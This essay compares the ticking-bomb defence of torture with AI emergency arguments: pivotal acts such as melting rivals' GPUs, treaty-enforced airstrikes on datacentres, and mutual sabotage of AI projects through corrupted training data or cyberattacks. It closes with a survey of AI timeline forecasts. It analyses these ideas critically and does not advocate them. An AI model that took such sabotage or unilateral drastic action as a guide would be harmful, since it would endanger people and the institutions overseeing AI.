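# The Ticking-Bomb Critique and AI Emergency Scenarios

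## What is the ticking-bomb argument, and what do its critics object to?

The ticking-bomb argument is a defence of torture in extreme cases. Its proponents ask the listener to imagine that the police are holding a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, that the bomb will soon explode, and that he will reveal its location only under torture. If the listener agrees that the police may torture him, then torture is sometimes permissible, and perhaps the law should sometimes permit it. Versions of the story are old, and the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz (2004), in *Tortured Reasoning*, counts Jeremy Bentham, Jean-Paul Sartre and Michael Walzer among the philosophers who have discussed one. The story became common in political debate after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States began to interrogate suspected members of al-Qaeda by methods that included waterboarding.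 The political theorist Edward Hall (2023), in *Torture & Ticking Bombs*, reports that the former British prime ministers Boris Johnson and Theresa May appealed to ticking bombs before a parliamentary committee to defend the possibility of authorising torture or other cruel treatment.

Some people who worry about advanced AI reason in a similar way. They imagine that a machine is about to escape its makers' control, or that a rival laboratory is about to build such a machine, and that a single drastic act would avert the disaster. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over the torture version for about fifty years, and many of the objections have little to do with torture in particular.

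### The argument, step by step

The philosopher Henry Shue gave an early and influential version of the argument in his 1978 essay *Torture*. The passage, which Fritz Allhoff (2009) quotes in *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?*, describes a fanatic who has hidden a nuclear bomb in central Paris, set to go off soon, and who would rather die than help stop his own plot. There is no time to evacuate the inhabitants "or even the movable art treasures", and the only remaining way to prevent the explosion is to torture him until he reveals the bomb's location, then disarm it. Shue did not advocate torture. According to a Pomona College course page, he proposed in the same essay that killing in war can be justified only if the victim is not defenceless, a condition that a bound captive does not meet.

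Later writers changed the details. In Michael Levin's *Newsweek* version, an atomic bomb in Manhattan is set to go off at noon and the police catch the terrorist at ten in the morning, so millions would die if they waited for his lawyer. In *The Truth about Torture* (2005), the columnist Charles Krauthammer put a million people at risk with one hour left. In one example from Dershowitz's *Is There a Torturous Road to Justice?* (2001), the captive is a kidnapper rather than a terrorist, who has buried a child in a box with two hours of oxygen and refuses to say where.

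Written out, the argument common to these stories goes like this:

1. A grave harm is imminent: the bomb will go off within hours and kill a great many people.
2. This captive knows how to prevent it, because he knows where the bomb is.
3. Torturing him will make him tell the truth, soon enough for someone to disarm the bomb.
4. Nothing else will prevent the harm.
5. So it is permissible to torture this captive, here and now.

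The conclusion does not quite follow from the four premises, because they are all factual claims and the conclusion is a claim about what people may do. The argument also needs the moral premise that one may do something as bad as torture to one person when nothing else will save many others from something far worse. The people who tell the story seldom state this premise, and they choose a nuclear bomb and a guilty man so that nobody will ask for it.

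There are two common ways to defend torture in the ticking-bomb case. A consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, can say that the deaths of a million people outweigh the pain of one. Krauthammer makes this kind of argument when he appeals to a "rational moral calculus". Other philosophers hold that some acts are wrong whatever the balance of results, but that the prohibition no longer applies once the stakes pass a threshold of catastrophe. The legal scholar Charles Fried held a view like this in 1978 and later gave it up. In his essay *Heaven* he asks how certain the catastrophe must be before the prohibition lapses, and how many people it must threaten. He also asks what a defender of torture would do with a terrorist who had been trained to be immune to pain but had a young child. If the numbers alone justify torture, they would seem to justify torturing the child.

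Krauthammer stipulates that the captive knows where the bomb is, but he does not claim that torture will work. He asks whether you may hang the man by his thumbs if you have "the slightest belief" that doing so will get you the information, and he answers that you have a moral duty to. Multiplying even a small chance of success by a million lives can seem to justify this, but the same calculation would also justify torturing a man who only *might* know, and then other prisoners who are even less likely to know.

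### From one captive to a policy

The ticking-bomb argument's conclusion covers the torture of one captive on one occasion. Someone could accept it in full and still reject the idea that a state should write an exception into its law, train people to use it and decide who may invoke it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats the morality of a one-off act and the legalisation of torture as separate questions.

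Krauthammer moves from the captive to a policy in a few lines, arguing that once the case establishes that torture is sometimes permissible, the only question left is when. Kim Lane Scheppele criticizes the same move in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*. She argues that the hypothetical gets people to admit that saving enough lives would justify the technique, which leaves them arguing only about how bad the consequences have to be. Because a missed attack in a war on terrorism could always have enormous consequences, that argument favors torture.

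What Krauthammer goes on to propose bears her out, I think it is fair to conclude, because his policy reaches further than his story.

He would keep an absolute ban for the armed forces and make two exceptions outside them. One is the ticking bomb, where interrogators could use anything rationally related to getting accurate information. The other is the high-level terrorist with "slow-fuse" information, such as Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, where the harshness of the treatment would be proportional to the value of what he knows. This second exception does not require imminent harm. Interrogators would need written permission from a cabinet-level official or a special court, unless time was too short, in which case they could seek approval within about 24 hours afterward. The ticking-bomb case, which was supposed to justify the arrangement, would therefore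 be reviewed only after the fact.

Dershowitz makes a different argument, which critics often miss. He says that he opposes torture as a normative matter, but predicts that officials facing a real ticking bomb would torture whatever the law said. He sees the choice as one between torture in secret and torture for which someone has to answer. He therefore proposes a "torture warrant", an order by which a judge would authorise specified, non-lethal torture in advance. He traces the idea to a stay in Israel in the late 1980s, when the security service was using what it called "moderate physical pressure" on suspects. When he condemned the practice in his lectures, people from across the political spectrum asked him about the ticking bomb. He concluded that an extraordinarily rare case was being used to justify a pervasive system. He challenged his audiences, if that case was really their reason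 for allowing the practice, to limit it to that case and require a judge's approval first.

This is a better argument than the one about the captive in Paris, because it does not depend on anyone's moral judgment about an imaginary man. Its weak point is the claim that warrants would limit torture. Dershowitz himself wrote in 2001 that officers with limited authority to torture "will expand its use", but he expects them to expand it less under a judge's supervision. Fried thinks recent history counts against this. The highest levels of government under George W. Bush permitted certain techniques in some very limited cases, and the use of torture spread anyway, though their permission was surely harder to get than a magistrate's signature.

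According to Fried, the judge Richard Posner thought torture necessary on rare occasions but wanted the law to ban it outright, with unacknowledged exceptions, because any regular procedure would become routine. The philosopher Jeff McMahan notes in *Torture, Morality, and Law* (2006) that the ticking bomb is the example most often cited to show that torture for information is permissible. Jamie Mayerfeld reports that McMahan accepts that such torture can be permissible in principle but still supports an absolute legal ban. Accepting the argument about the captive therefore doesn't commit someone to any of the policies based on it.

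### Shue's objections

Shue criticized his own example 28 years later in *Torture in Dreamland* (Shue, 2006). He argues that it is more favourable than the reality it is supposed to inform us about, because it relies on what he calls idealization and abstraction. Idealization adds favourable features that reality lacks, and abstraction leaves out unfavourable features that reality has.

One idealization in the ticking-bomb story is that the police have the right man, who is the bomber and knows where the bomb is. Hall notes that real authorities hold someone they suspect of knowing about a possible attack, and the story leaves out the moral harm of torturing the wrong person. The philosopher David Luban has drawn up a much longer list of the story's assumptions. Hall finds two more idealizations in Shue's paper: that torture will produce a prompt and accurate answer, and that it will happen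 only once. He argues that the less reliable torture is, the more often it will happen, because officials who are convinced that an attack is coming will probably move on to the next-best suspect if the first gives them nothing useful.

Shue's example of abstraction is that the story leaves out the institution torture requires. The torturer is skilled enough to get the truth within the hour, but the story doesn't explain where the torturer learned this skill. To have such a person ready, a state has to recruit and train torturers beforehand and keep them on afterwards. A defender could repair the idealizations, at least on paper, by replacing the certainties with probabilities and checking whether the calculation still favours torture. That would not repair the abstraction, because the calculation would still omit the burden of maintaining the institution, which the state bears whether or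 not a bomb ever turns up.

Shue draws two rules from this. The first is not to base general policy on exceptional cases. It applies even if a real ticking-bomb case occurs someday, because a policy made for that case will also govern all the others. The second is not to base institutional preparations on imaginary cases. It applies directly to the torture warrant, an institution designed around a case that Dershowitz himself calls extraordinarily rare.

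Shue also changed his mind. In 1978 he distinguished torture meant to terrorise people from torture meant to extract information, and allowed that the second kind might, in theory, be justified. Fried describes this as locking a theoretical door with a practical key, because the exception exists but nobody could ever be sure enough of the facts, or confine the practice tightly enough, to use it. By 2006 Shue had withdrawn the exception, largely because the ticking-bomb case leaves out the institution that torture requires. A government cannot choose a competent act of torture that happens once and leaves nothing behind. His later view matches the UN Convention against Torture, part of US law since 1994, under which no exceptional circumstances, including war or any other public emergency, can justify torture.

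Fried thinks even this concedes too much, because an objection about uncertainty and institutions no longer applies if someone stipulates those problems away. He thinks torture is wrong even if it averts a disaster and has no side effects. He may be right, but his objection depends on what torture is, and it doesn't obviously apply to other drastic acts, such as shutting down somebody else's computers.

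Shue's objection does carry over, because torture in the ticking-bomb story is, as Hall writes, "a placeholder for any sort of immoral but effective action". At most, the story supports the idea that leaders must sometimes do wrong to prevent a catastrophe, and it cannot show which wrongs would actually prevent one. Allhoff, who defends the use of such cases, replies that "the real world doesn't work that way" is no answer to a question about an imagined world, but he agrees that their defenders still have to show how the cases bear on the real one.

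With the placeholder left blank, three charges remain against anyone who argues in this way.

One objection is that the person presenting the scenario hides uncertainty. They state as fact that the captive knows, though an interrogator could only estimate how likely that is, and the listener's verdict then depends on this assumption.

Another objection is that the teller conceals institutionalization, in which an act meant as a rare exception becomes routine and acquires staff, training and budgets. The story starts with the captive already in the room and ends when the bomb is safe, so it leaves out the preparations and the aftermath.

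The last objection is that whoever tells the story portrays the decision-makers too favorably. Krauthammer would leave torture to specialists "known not to abuse it", under leaders who do only what is necessary. In his scenario, none of the people in charge are frightened or mistaken about the captive's identity.

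## Which AI scenarios have the same form?

These charges apply to AI only if someone argues about AI the way Krauthammer argues about the captive. Four arguments about advanced AI come close. They recommend different actions, from destroying the world's computer chips to building the dangerous technology faster, and some of the people who make them are more serious than others.

### A single act that ends the danger

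The AI scenario most like the ticking bomb is the "pivotal act". The term was defined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects that an AI far smarter than humans would kill everyone if people built it with present methods. His definition is much milder than the example that made the term famous. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Curing cancer or proving the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't qualify, because the danger from AI would be the same the day after. The entry compares the situation to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a fatal one. Raising the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising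 it from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

This definition doesn't require force. Arbital's candidates include human intelligence enhancement and a limited AI that could copy human researchers into computers and run them fast enough to work out how to make AI safe. The only candidate that sounds coercive is an AI that prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, and even there the hope is that the measure would be temporary and the collateral damage acceptable.

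In argument, "pivotal act" usually means a single large action meant to end the danger from unsafe AI, such as disabling all rival AI projects. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post, the term dates from 2015 but spread quickly only after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and most readers picked up its meaning from context without reading the entry that defined it. The post criticizes the looser use of the term for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years.

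That sense comes largely from one example, "melt all GPUs". GPUs are the chips on which companies train and run large AI systems. A wiki page also titled *Pivotal act* traces the wording to a dialogue between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which the idea is to build self-replicating nanomachines and use them only to melt every GPU. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, Yudkowsky wrote "burn all GPUs" instead and added that he did not think anyone should do this, a caveat that people who quote the example often drop. The nanomachines would have to hunt for chips across a complicated world, which would make them needlessly hard to control. He chose the example because every pivotal act he knew of was politically unmentionable, and he wanted one he could honestly disown if it shocked someone. He called it a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would have to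 be to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe. He asks whether the proposed method would work on an AI strong enough to shut down all the world's GPUs. He thinks that usually either the AI would be too weak to do this or the method would fail on one that was strong enough.

The caveat applies only to the example, not to the argument behind it. Yudkowsky held in 2022 that whoever first has artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can match people at most intellectual work) must carry out some pivotal act while few others have it. He argued that GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so about two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five other groups could too. If the leader abstained, that would delay the danger only by about that long, and a weak, harmless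 AI would not help because it could not stop the others. For Yudkowsky, the stakes justify extreme measures, as the million lives do for Krauthammer. He wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task if it had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wrote the argument out as three steps in 2022, after hearing it from dozens of people in the social circles around effective altruism:

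1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes a safe one but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably develop an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group, if it trusts its AGI to follow instructions, should use it to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware.

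Critch accepts the danger in step 1. He also accepts step 2, but would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". He rejects the conclusion because a group with startling new capabilities could show them to influential outsiders and get their help with regulation. Some of the people he heard the argument from were joking or left it unclear whether they were. He reports that at least a dozen were serious and told him that AI companies ought to shut down their competitors by force because otherwise nobody would. He also reports that the leading companies did not seem to hold this view. His is a single account of private conversations, and it is evidence that some people believed the argument, but not that anyone had a plan.

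*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* gives a more guarded published version. It moves from the danger to the pivotal act by saying that if it makes sense to build such an AI at all, the "obvious thing" to do with it is to prevent other AIs from destroying the world. It then argues that an AI capable of this would be very difficult to use safely. Yudkowsky's list has the same structure, and in both the pivotal act appears among the reasons for expecting disaster.

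The three-step argument that Critch criticizes leaves out its moral premise, as the ticking-bomb argument does. It also leaves out the claim that nothing else will work, which Critch attacks. People who tell the torture story usually state that claim. It is easier to overlook in the AI version because "allows other projects to continue" sounds as if the group could only attack its rivals or do nothing.

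The cases differ in two more ways. The police already hold the captive, whereas the AI group would first have to build the kind of machine it fears. And disarming a bomb ends the threat, whereas burning GPUs would only delay it, because people can make more. One participant in the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* grants that a delay can be pivotal if there is also a plan to turn the extra years into lasting safety.

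In the same discussion, two people disagreed about whether the danger from AI is like a ticking bomb. A critic suspected that the term encourages thoughts of heroic actions, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safe. He granted that an armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by landing in the control room, shooting everyone and stopping the reactor safely, but most of a nuclear plant's safety comes from layers of ordinary precaution. A defender of the term replied that AGI is new in history, and that you can't use a general distrust of heroism to tell when you are in the exceptional case. I think that reply is correct, but it shows only that history can't rule out a decisive moment, and anyone who wants to act on the exception still has to show that this is one.

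### An airstrike announced in advance

The second scenario started as a serious policy proposal. In a 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap as training methods improved. Governments and militaries would get no exemptions. Countries would sign agreements to stop the work from moving abroad, and would track every GPU sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

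In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky restated the policy in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Under the treaty he wants, a limited number of data centres would hold all the specialized chips for large AI systems, and people could use them only under international supervision. He does not deny that this is a call for force, but he distinguishes lawful force from unlawful violence. In a well-run state, people know the rules in advance, and a person who pays his taxes can be confident that nobody will shoot him for tax evasion. Force under the treaty should likewise be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He also argues that unlawful violence by individuals would not stop AI, because each company and researcher is replaceable.

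Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks the great powers should tell it, sincerely, that they are terrified and will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer a strike with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for North Korea, but he thinks fear of nuclear retaliation should not prevent the strike.

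Critics have often reported the proposal as "bombing datacenters", or even "nuking" them. Yudkowsky calls both quotations fabricated, and says that no one would need more than a conventional missile. Speaking off the cuff in 2023, he had imagined a treaty that the United States and China would enforce with nuclear weapons, but he later withdrew the remark and apologized. The misquotations leave out the treaty, the warning and the diplomacy, which reduces the proposal to a ticking-bomb story in which someone bombs a dangerous building.

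Yudkowsky justifies the blunt wording by writing that wars start when one side fails to predict that the other will fight. He mentions the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic warnings as conciliatory. The example supports him less than he thinks. Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had persuaded himself and Hitler that the British were bluffing, so a plainer warning might have changed nothing, since a warning can only avert force if the other side believes it.

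### Sabotage between states

Governments have a different role in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the data company Scale AI. They introduce a condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name is based on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

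The reasoning takes the form of a dilemma. If a rival loses control of a very powerful AI, everyone's survival is at risk. If the rival keeps control, it could impose its will on everyone else, which also puts their survival at risk. Either way, the other states have reason to stop the project before it finishes. An official in a threatened state therefore doesn't have to know whether the rival's safety measures work, but he still has to know that the project is close to producing something decisive, which the dilemma doesn't establish.

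Hendrycks and his co-authors set out a ladder of responses:

- Spies read the rival developers' messages and get into their devices and facilities.
- Saboteurs secretly degrade training, for example by corrupting data or making GPUs fail more often.
- Hackers openly attack data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that feed them.
- Armed forces strike the data centres physically, a step that the three authors think is probably unnecessary.
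- The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

It is less clear how far they recommend any of this than how far Yudkowsky recommends his airstrike. They say MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. But they also advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects. They want rivals to agree on what each rung of the ladder means, to build data centres far from cities, and to permit inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer services. They expect the standoff to delay superintelligence and eventually to give way to slow, jointly supervised development. They are serious about the proposal, though they hope the threats alone will be enough.

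In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), critics of the AI race are partly sympathetic to MAIM. They do not count it as a form of racing, since deterrence slows both sides down, and they grant that it would prevent a race and its harms. But they worry that if the leading projects become very hard to hack or sabotage, the middle of the ladder would be gone and deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which they call dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues foresee some of this. They argue that burying a data centre would take years, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff, and they suggest that states formally agree not to try. Their case against underground construction is persuasive, but it applies less to a project that simply gets better at computer security, which would create the same problem at lower cost.

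### Building it first

Unlike these three arguments, which end with somebody stopping an AI project, the race argument ends with somebody building one. Its simplest version is that a worse actor will build powerful AI if we don't, that this would be a catastrophe, that no agreement will prevent it, and that we should therefore build it first, taking risks we would otherwise refuse.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose the argument, describe two political forms of it. In one, opponents of regulation resist even mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities in case it lets China win. In the other, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposes a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say the project would gather top researchers and huge numbers of chips in a desert compound to gain a monopoly on strategic power. They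 expect it to fail to secure that monopoly, because satellites would see the compound and China would not wait for the result.

They also show how the argument can raise people's tolerance for risk. When physicists on the original Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. The three authors fear that officials in an AI race could accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

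Individual researchers use a version of the argument too. Yudkowsky observes that they tell themselves giving up their salaries would not help humanity much, because someone else would take their place, and he concedes this. The race argument and his own proposal therefore share the premise that restraint by one company or country changes almost nothing. He infers that restraint has to be universal, but someone who thinks universal restraint is impossible can take the same premise as a reason to hurry.

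The race argument is also implicit in the pivotal act. A group must build the first safe AGI before it can use it to shut down everyone else's projects, so anyone who accepts Critch's step 3 for a particular group has a reason to want that group to go faster.

### How close each one comes

The table sets out what someone has to accept in order to accept each argument.

| | Pivotal act | Airstrike under a treaty | Sabotage between states | Building first |
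|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Another group builds unsafe AGI | Someone defies the ban and trains a superintelligence | A rival gains a monopoly on power, or loses control of its AI | A worse actor gets powerful AI first |
| **Taken as known** | The acting group's AGI is safe and somebody else's will not be | The data centre exists and is dangerous | The rival is close to a decisive advance | The rival won't stop, and one's own AI will stay under control |
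| **Act** | Destroy or disable all rival hardware | Conventional strike, after a warning | Spying, then hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks and perhaps missiles | Build as fast as possible |
| **Why it should work** | Nobody can train AGI without chips | The strike removes the site and keeps the ban credible | Projects are easy to damage, so the threat deters | An early lead lasts |
| **Why nothing else will** | Others catch up within years, and weak AI can't stop them | Diplomacy has failed, and one exception defeats the ban | Rivals would cheat on a voluntary halt | Rivals would cheat on any agreement |
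| **Who acts** | The first group to have AGI | States that signed the treaty | Any rival state | A company or a government |
| **Does it happen once?** | Supposedly | Whenever someone defies the ban | No, and the target can retaliate in kind | No, because each new generation of AI reopens the race |

Only the pivotal act, in the version that Critch heard, is a true ticking-bomb case. A single actor decides alone, without warning its targets, and the case for the act depends on the actor's own judgment of the facts. It differs from the torture story in how much time the actor has. Shue's bomb leaves no time to evacuate Paris, while Yudkowsky's estimate gives the leading group about two years. Two years is short for international politics but long enough to try something else first, so the case for the pivotal act depends much more on the claim that nothing else will work than the case for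 torture does in Paris.

The airstrike is not a ticking-bomb case as long as it comes with the treaty. Yudkowsky argues publicly for a rule, so readers can judge its inspections, drawbacks and likely mistakes. Advance notice alone would not settle the matter, since a state could also announce that it tortures terrorists. The more important difference is that even an innocent suspect can avoid the strike. A government falsely suspected of running a secret training site can let inspectors in, whereas a prisoner who doesn't know where the bomb is has nothing to tell his interrogators. A strike on a country without warning, based on one intelligence report, would allow neither public judgment of the rule nor a chance for an innocent government to clear itself.

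MAIM belongs with the treaty when it works, because a state that knows the threat can avoid triggering it. The covert steps on its escalation ladder don't fit this model well. Deterrence requires each side to know that the other is ready to attack, but Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend some cyberattacks because they leave few signs, and they note that training runs are unpredictable enough to provide cover. A government whose training run fails may then be unable to tell sabotage from a bug. If the threats fail, an official who believes that a rival is weeks from superintelligence has to decide whether to use missiles in conditions much like those of the ticking-bomb scenario.

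The race argument makes the same inference as the ticking-bomb story but has almost nothing else in common with it. No single act ends the danger, because whoever is ahead this year has to stay ahead next year. Acting also changes the threat. Interrogating a prisoner does not make the bomb go off sooner, but a government that speeds up its AI programme gives its rivals a reason to speed up theirs, and they can cite its programme as proof that the race argument was right.

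## What if the facts are only probable?

A ticking-bomb story tells its listener things that no interrogator could be sure of. Luban (2008), in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb*, lists eight of them. Before torture could be the answer, the interrogators would have to know that:

- there is a ticking bomb;
- they have captured the right person;
- he knows where the bomb is;
- he won't talk without torture;
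- torture is likely to make him talk;
- he can't hold out, or mislead them, until the bomb goes off;
- the torture won't kill him or knock him unconscious;
- nothing else, such as evacuating the building, would save the people in danger.

Only one of the eight conditions, that torture is likely to make the captive talk, leaves room for doubt. Luban thinks all eight are extremely unlikely to hold at once, and he suspects that anger at the captive explains part of the story's appeal. He also examined three supposedly real ticking-bomb cases and found them at best disputed and at worst "outright urban legends".

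People have often cited the following three cases as proof that torture saves lives, but each fails a different item on the list.

In January 1995 a fire in a Manila flat led police to Abdul Hakim Murad, who had been mixing explosives there with Ramzi Yousef, the organiser of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Philippine officers tortured Murad for weeks. Dershowitz has cited the case as a success, because the two men's plan to blow up about a dozen American airliners over the Pacific never went ahead. But the police had another way to learn about the plan, because they had also found Yousef's laptop in the flat with details of it. They didn't know of any ticking bomb when they started, and weeks of torture would have been too slow to stop one about to explode.

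In August 2003 Lieutenant Colonel Allen West, an American officer in Iraq, heard that an Iraqi policeman named Hamoodi was involved in a plot to kill him. West's soldiers beat Hamoodi, and West fired a pistol beside his head. Hamoodi then gave names. The soldiers detained at least one man and searched his house, but found no weapons or plans for an attack. Hamoodi later said fear and pain had made him say meaningless things. West later admitted he might have been wrong about Hamoodi.

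The CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah 83 times in August 2002 because it believed he was a leader of al-Qaeda who knew about the next attack. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, he had told FBI agents that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed planned the September 11 attacks before the CIA began using harsh methods. After the waterboarding, the CIA's interrogators concluded that he had not been hiding information about a new plot. A former CIA officer said on television in 2007 that Abu Zubaydah had given in after about 35 seconds, but later admitted he had not been there.

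Three bad examples can't prove that there will never be a good one, but if defenders of torture had a clear case, they would presumably cite it instead of these. West and the CIA were also fairly sure, based on what looked to them like good intelligence, and they were wrong.

### The same conditions for AI

Anyone who wants to prevent an AI disaster by destroying, sabotaging or outrunning someone's project needs five things to be true: the danger is real, it is imminent, this project is the source of it, the act will work, and nothing else will. Luban's eight conditions fit fairly easily under these five. The ticking bomb stands for a real and imminent danger, and the captive stands for the project. Luban's doubts about whether the captive will talk in time correspond to doubts about whether the act will work.

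The AI scenarios are more uncertain than the ticking bomb because people disagree about whether this kind of danger exists at all. A detective may doubt that there is a bomb in Paris, but he doesn't doubt that bombs explode. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that the AI danger is real in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That claim combines several others. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, breaks the book's case into three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this is clearly doomed. The review also identifies two more premises that the book relies on but barely argues for. A reviewer for the website Lawfare calls the central thesis unproven and says it depends on three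 open questions.

An unproven claim may still be true, and many researchers take this one seriously. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts of 1,580 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median answer was a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The mean was about 18%, and about a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented. The answers are also opinions about something that has never happened, so they can't be checked against a record. Still, they show that most of the field disagrees both with people who treat the danger as a fact and with people who treat it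 as a fantasy.

The source of the danger is also harder to identify in an AI emergency. The police have one captive, and if he planted the bomb, they can ignore everyone else. But if the danger comes from methods that all the leading companies use, no single project is the source, and stopping one leaves the others running.

Whether the act will work depends on the project and on what everyone else does next, so anyone who predicts that it will work has to predict both.

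The claim that nothing else will work depends mostly on how much time is left, because there are many alternatives with ten years to spare but there may be none with two weeks.

### How soon?

Forecasters disagree about the time available by decades, and some of them changed their minds sharply during 2026.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up very quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo and his coauthors define this as an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines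 Update* that their dates "haven't changed much" and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

Less than three months later, they moved their dates considerably earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

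The main reason for the change was a single report by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the report's main finding, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and his co-authors took this to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their own model had given that less than a 4% chance of being true by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They looked for an explanation of the model's error but could not settle on one.

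The evidence for the headline figure is weaker than it first appears. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Lorica still thinks the central finding is significant, which is probably right, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

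In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the evidence. From figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies, he estimates that AI can complete tasks with 80% reliability if they would take a person about nine minutes at Google, or about 16 minutes at OpenAI after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks predict tasks 33 to 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario predicts tasks more than 100 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is growing.

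Naam and METR are partly measuring different things. How long an AI can work alone is different from how much it speeds up a researcher who checks its work every few minutes. In the work METR studied, human researchers were still in control and mostly used the models as assistants. Both could be right about 2026, in which case they disagree about how soon AI will go from assisting researchers to replacing them.

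Other forecasts are much further apart. Inc. Russia reported in late November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone can grade such predictions, contrasts two of them. The *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for an AI that beats a top-decile expert at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person.

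The wording of the question matters about as much as who answers it. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when every occupation could be automated, the same group gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the team that ran the survey doesn't fully understand the 56-year gap.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that most people had expected it to be slower. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were furthest off, together with the general public. Company leaders had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Eighteen months is a short test, and a forecaster can be wrong about next year's models and right about 2050, but the results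 give people who rely on the late dates no reason to relax.

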